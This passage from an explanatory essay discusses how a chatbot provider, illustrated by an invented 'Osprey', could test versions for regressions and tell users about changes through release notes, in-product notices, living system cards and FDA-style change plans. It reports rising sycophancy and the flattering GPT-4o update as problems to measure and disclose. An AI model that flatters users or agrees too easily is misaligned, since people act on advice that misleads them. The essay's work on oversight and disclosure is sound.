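The rise from 8% to 11% is more than a third, so it passes the second test. The one-quarter threshold is a judgement, and the provider should choose a much lower one for replies about suicide. It should publish the rule before it has any results, because a company that has just worked for months on a new version will find it easy to argue that a three-point rise doesn't matter. The law won't set the threshold, as even California's SB 53 lets large developers choose their own.

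The provider should compare each new version with the version its current page describes, not just with the previous one. Otherwise, a rate that rises by one point per release could go from 8% to 12% without any single increase looking important.

Testing many behaviours at once also produces false alarms. If Osprey's provider runs 20 tests and nothing has changed, each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant rise, so the provider would get an average of one false alarm every two releases. Repeating any alarming test with a few thousand fresh prompts would remove nearly all of these. The provider can hold the release back until the repeat is finished.

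It may want to hold back 3.2 anyway and fix the flattery first, because the warnings Ibrahim and colleagues tested did so little to protect people.

### Telling users what changed

If the provider does release the new version, it could publish this note (the figures are invented):

> **What changed for you in Osprey 3.2 (14 September)**<br>
> Osprey is **worse** at avoiding flattery and easy agreement, which appeared in 11 of 100 test replies, up from 8. Before an important decision, it can help to ask Osprey for the best case against your view. It is **better** at giving sources when you ask for them. Of those sources, 3 in 100 do not exist, down from 6, so they are still worth looking up. Its Welsh has **not changed**, and it still makes more mistakes in Welsh than in English. You can switch back to Osprey 3.1 in Settings until 14 December.

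The bad news comes first because readers may stop after a line or two. The note also tells people what to do. It mentions Welsh because Welsh speakers would otherwise wonder whether the old warning still applied.

The summary page and the full report should both carry the date and version number, and old versions of both should stay online at permanent addresses. A student whose teacher asks in November about an essay from August needs to know how Osprey behaved in August. Journalists and regulators need the archive even more, because without it a company could quietly replace an embarrassing figure. The page should also separate changes in Osprey from corrections to the text, since "22%, previously 12%" might mean either that the chatbot got worse or that the earlier figure was a typo.

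Few people will read the note, so changes that affect safety need a notice in the product. This is practical, since OpenAI notified users inside ChatGPT when its June 2026 memory update reached them. Osprey's notice could appear once, the next time a user asks for personal advice: "This version agrees with people more often than the last one. See what changed."

Sometimes the provider also needs to warn people about answers they have already received. Restoring the old GPT-4o changed only later answers, so someone could still act in May on advice they had received on 26 April. Carmakers write to owners when they find a fault in cars they have already sold. A chatbot provider is better placed to warn its users because it often has the dated conversations on file. It could put a notice at the top of each affected conversation: "Osprey was too agreeable when you had this conversation. Check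 its advice before you act on it."

### Too many notices or too few

Telling users about every change would defeat the purpose of disclosure. In October 2026 alone, OpenAI listed 19 pieces of news about ChatGPT, including a new way to pay in Vietnam, a document-scanning feature, and changes to usage limits. Perhaps four of the 19 introduced or changed a model. If all 19 had come with pop-ups, users would have started ignoring them within weeks.

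A provider that worries about annoying people can easily tell them too little. Frequent updates make this worse, because each change seems too small to mention. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update was fairly subtle, but afterwards listed "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch" among its lessons.

Providers can avoid much of this conflict by using different places for different changes. A release note interrupts nobody, so it can include every change. The product itself should be reserved for the few that should make somebody act differently. For Osprey, it might work like this (all the changes are invented):

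| Change | Where the provider reports it |
|---|---|
| Fake references fall from 6 to 5 in 100, which could be chance | Release notes and full report |
| Fake references fall from 6 to 3 in 100 | The same, plus the summary page |
| Sycophantic replies rise from 8 to 11 in 100 | The same, plus a notice to people who ask for advice |
| Osprey can send emails for the user | The same, plus a notice to everyone before first use |

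ChatGPT's everyday model changed about once a month in 2026, and probably only some of those changes would have passed a sensible threshold for notifying users. A handful of notices a year is few enough for people to keep reading them. The provider should also put news about behaviour on a separate page, so that interested users don't have to search for it among updates about payment methods and sticker packs.

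### Living cards and change plans

Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose replacing the system card that a provider publishes once with a "living" card, in which the provider keeps a running record of the system's security and safety. Each safety flaw that the provider fixes would get an identifying number, like the CVE numbers that security specialists use for flaws in ordinary software. A library that runs Osprey could then check whether its version includes a particular fix.

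This suits faults that don't return once fixed, such as a trick that gets round a filter. It suits sycophancy less well, because the rate can fall in one version and rise in the next, so no provider can honestly mark it as closed. A card that is updated also needs an archive, or each update will erase the earlier version. When OpenAI added information about safeguards to its GPT-5.5 card in April 2026, it included a line with the date. That line tells readers that the card has changed, and an archive would let them compare the versions.

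Microsoft has a much simpler rule for designers: "Inform the user when the AI system adds or updates its capabilities." The rule is easy to remember and focuses on the user. But "capabilities" suggests new features, which companies are happy to announce anyway. The GPT-4o update made the model more flattering without adding a capability. The rule would be more useful if it also covered what a system now does worse. It would also need a threshold, because designers who followed it literally would notify users of every change.

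The most developed model comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices that use AI, such as software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Normally, a maker that significantly changes a device must apply to the FDA again, which discourages improvements. Since December 2022 the law has allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan instead, and in December 2024 the FDA published its final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI.

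The maker submits a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, what results they must achieve, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying each time. Changes outside the plan may need a new review. The guidance also covers how makers will tell users about updates, and recommends stating in the labelling that the device has such a plan.

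A chatbot's provider can't copy this exactly. Stroke software does one job, so its maker can list the likely changes and say what counts as a failure. People use Osprey for help with essays, recipes and family arguments, and its provider can't predict every way retraining might affect those uses. No regulator approves Osprey's updates, so the provider could also break its own plan or loosen the limits when they became inconvenient.

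The provider could still publish the plan in its full report. The plan would name the fixed tests, the thresholds for notifying users, the rate of sycophancy at which the provider would cancel a release, and how long users could keep the old version. If Osprey 3.3 then exceeded one of those limits and the provider released it anyway, anyone with the archived plan could show which limit it had exceeded.
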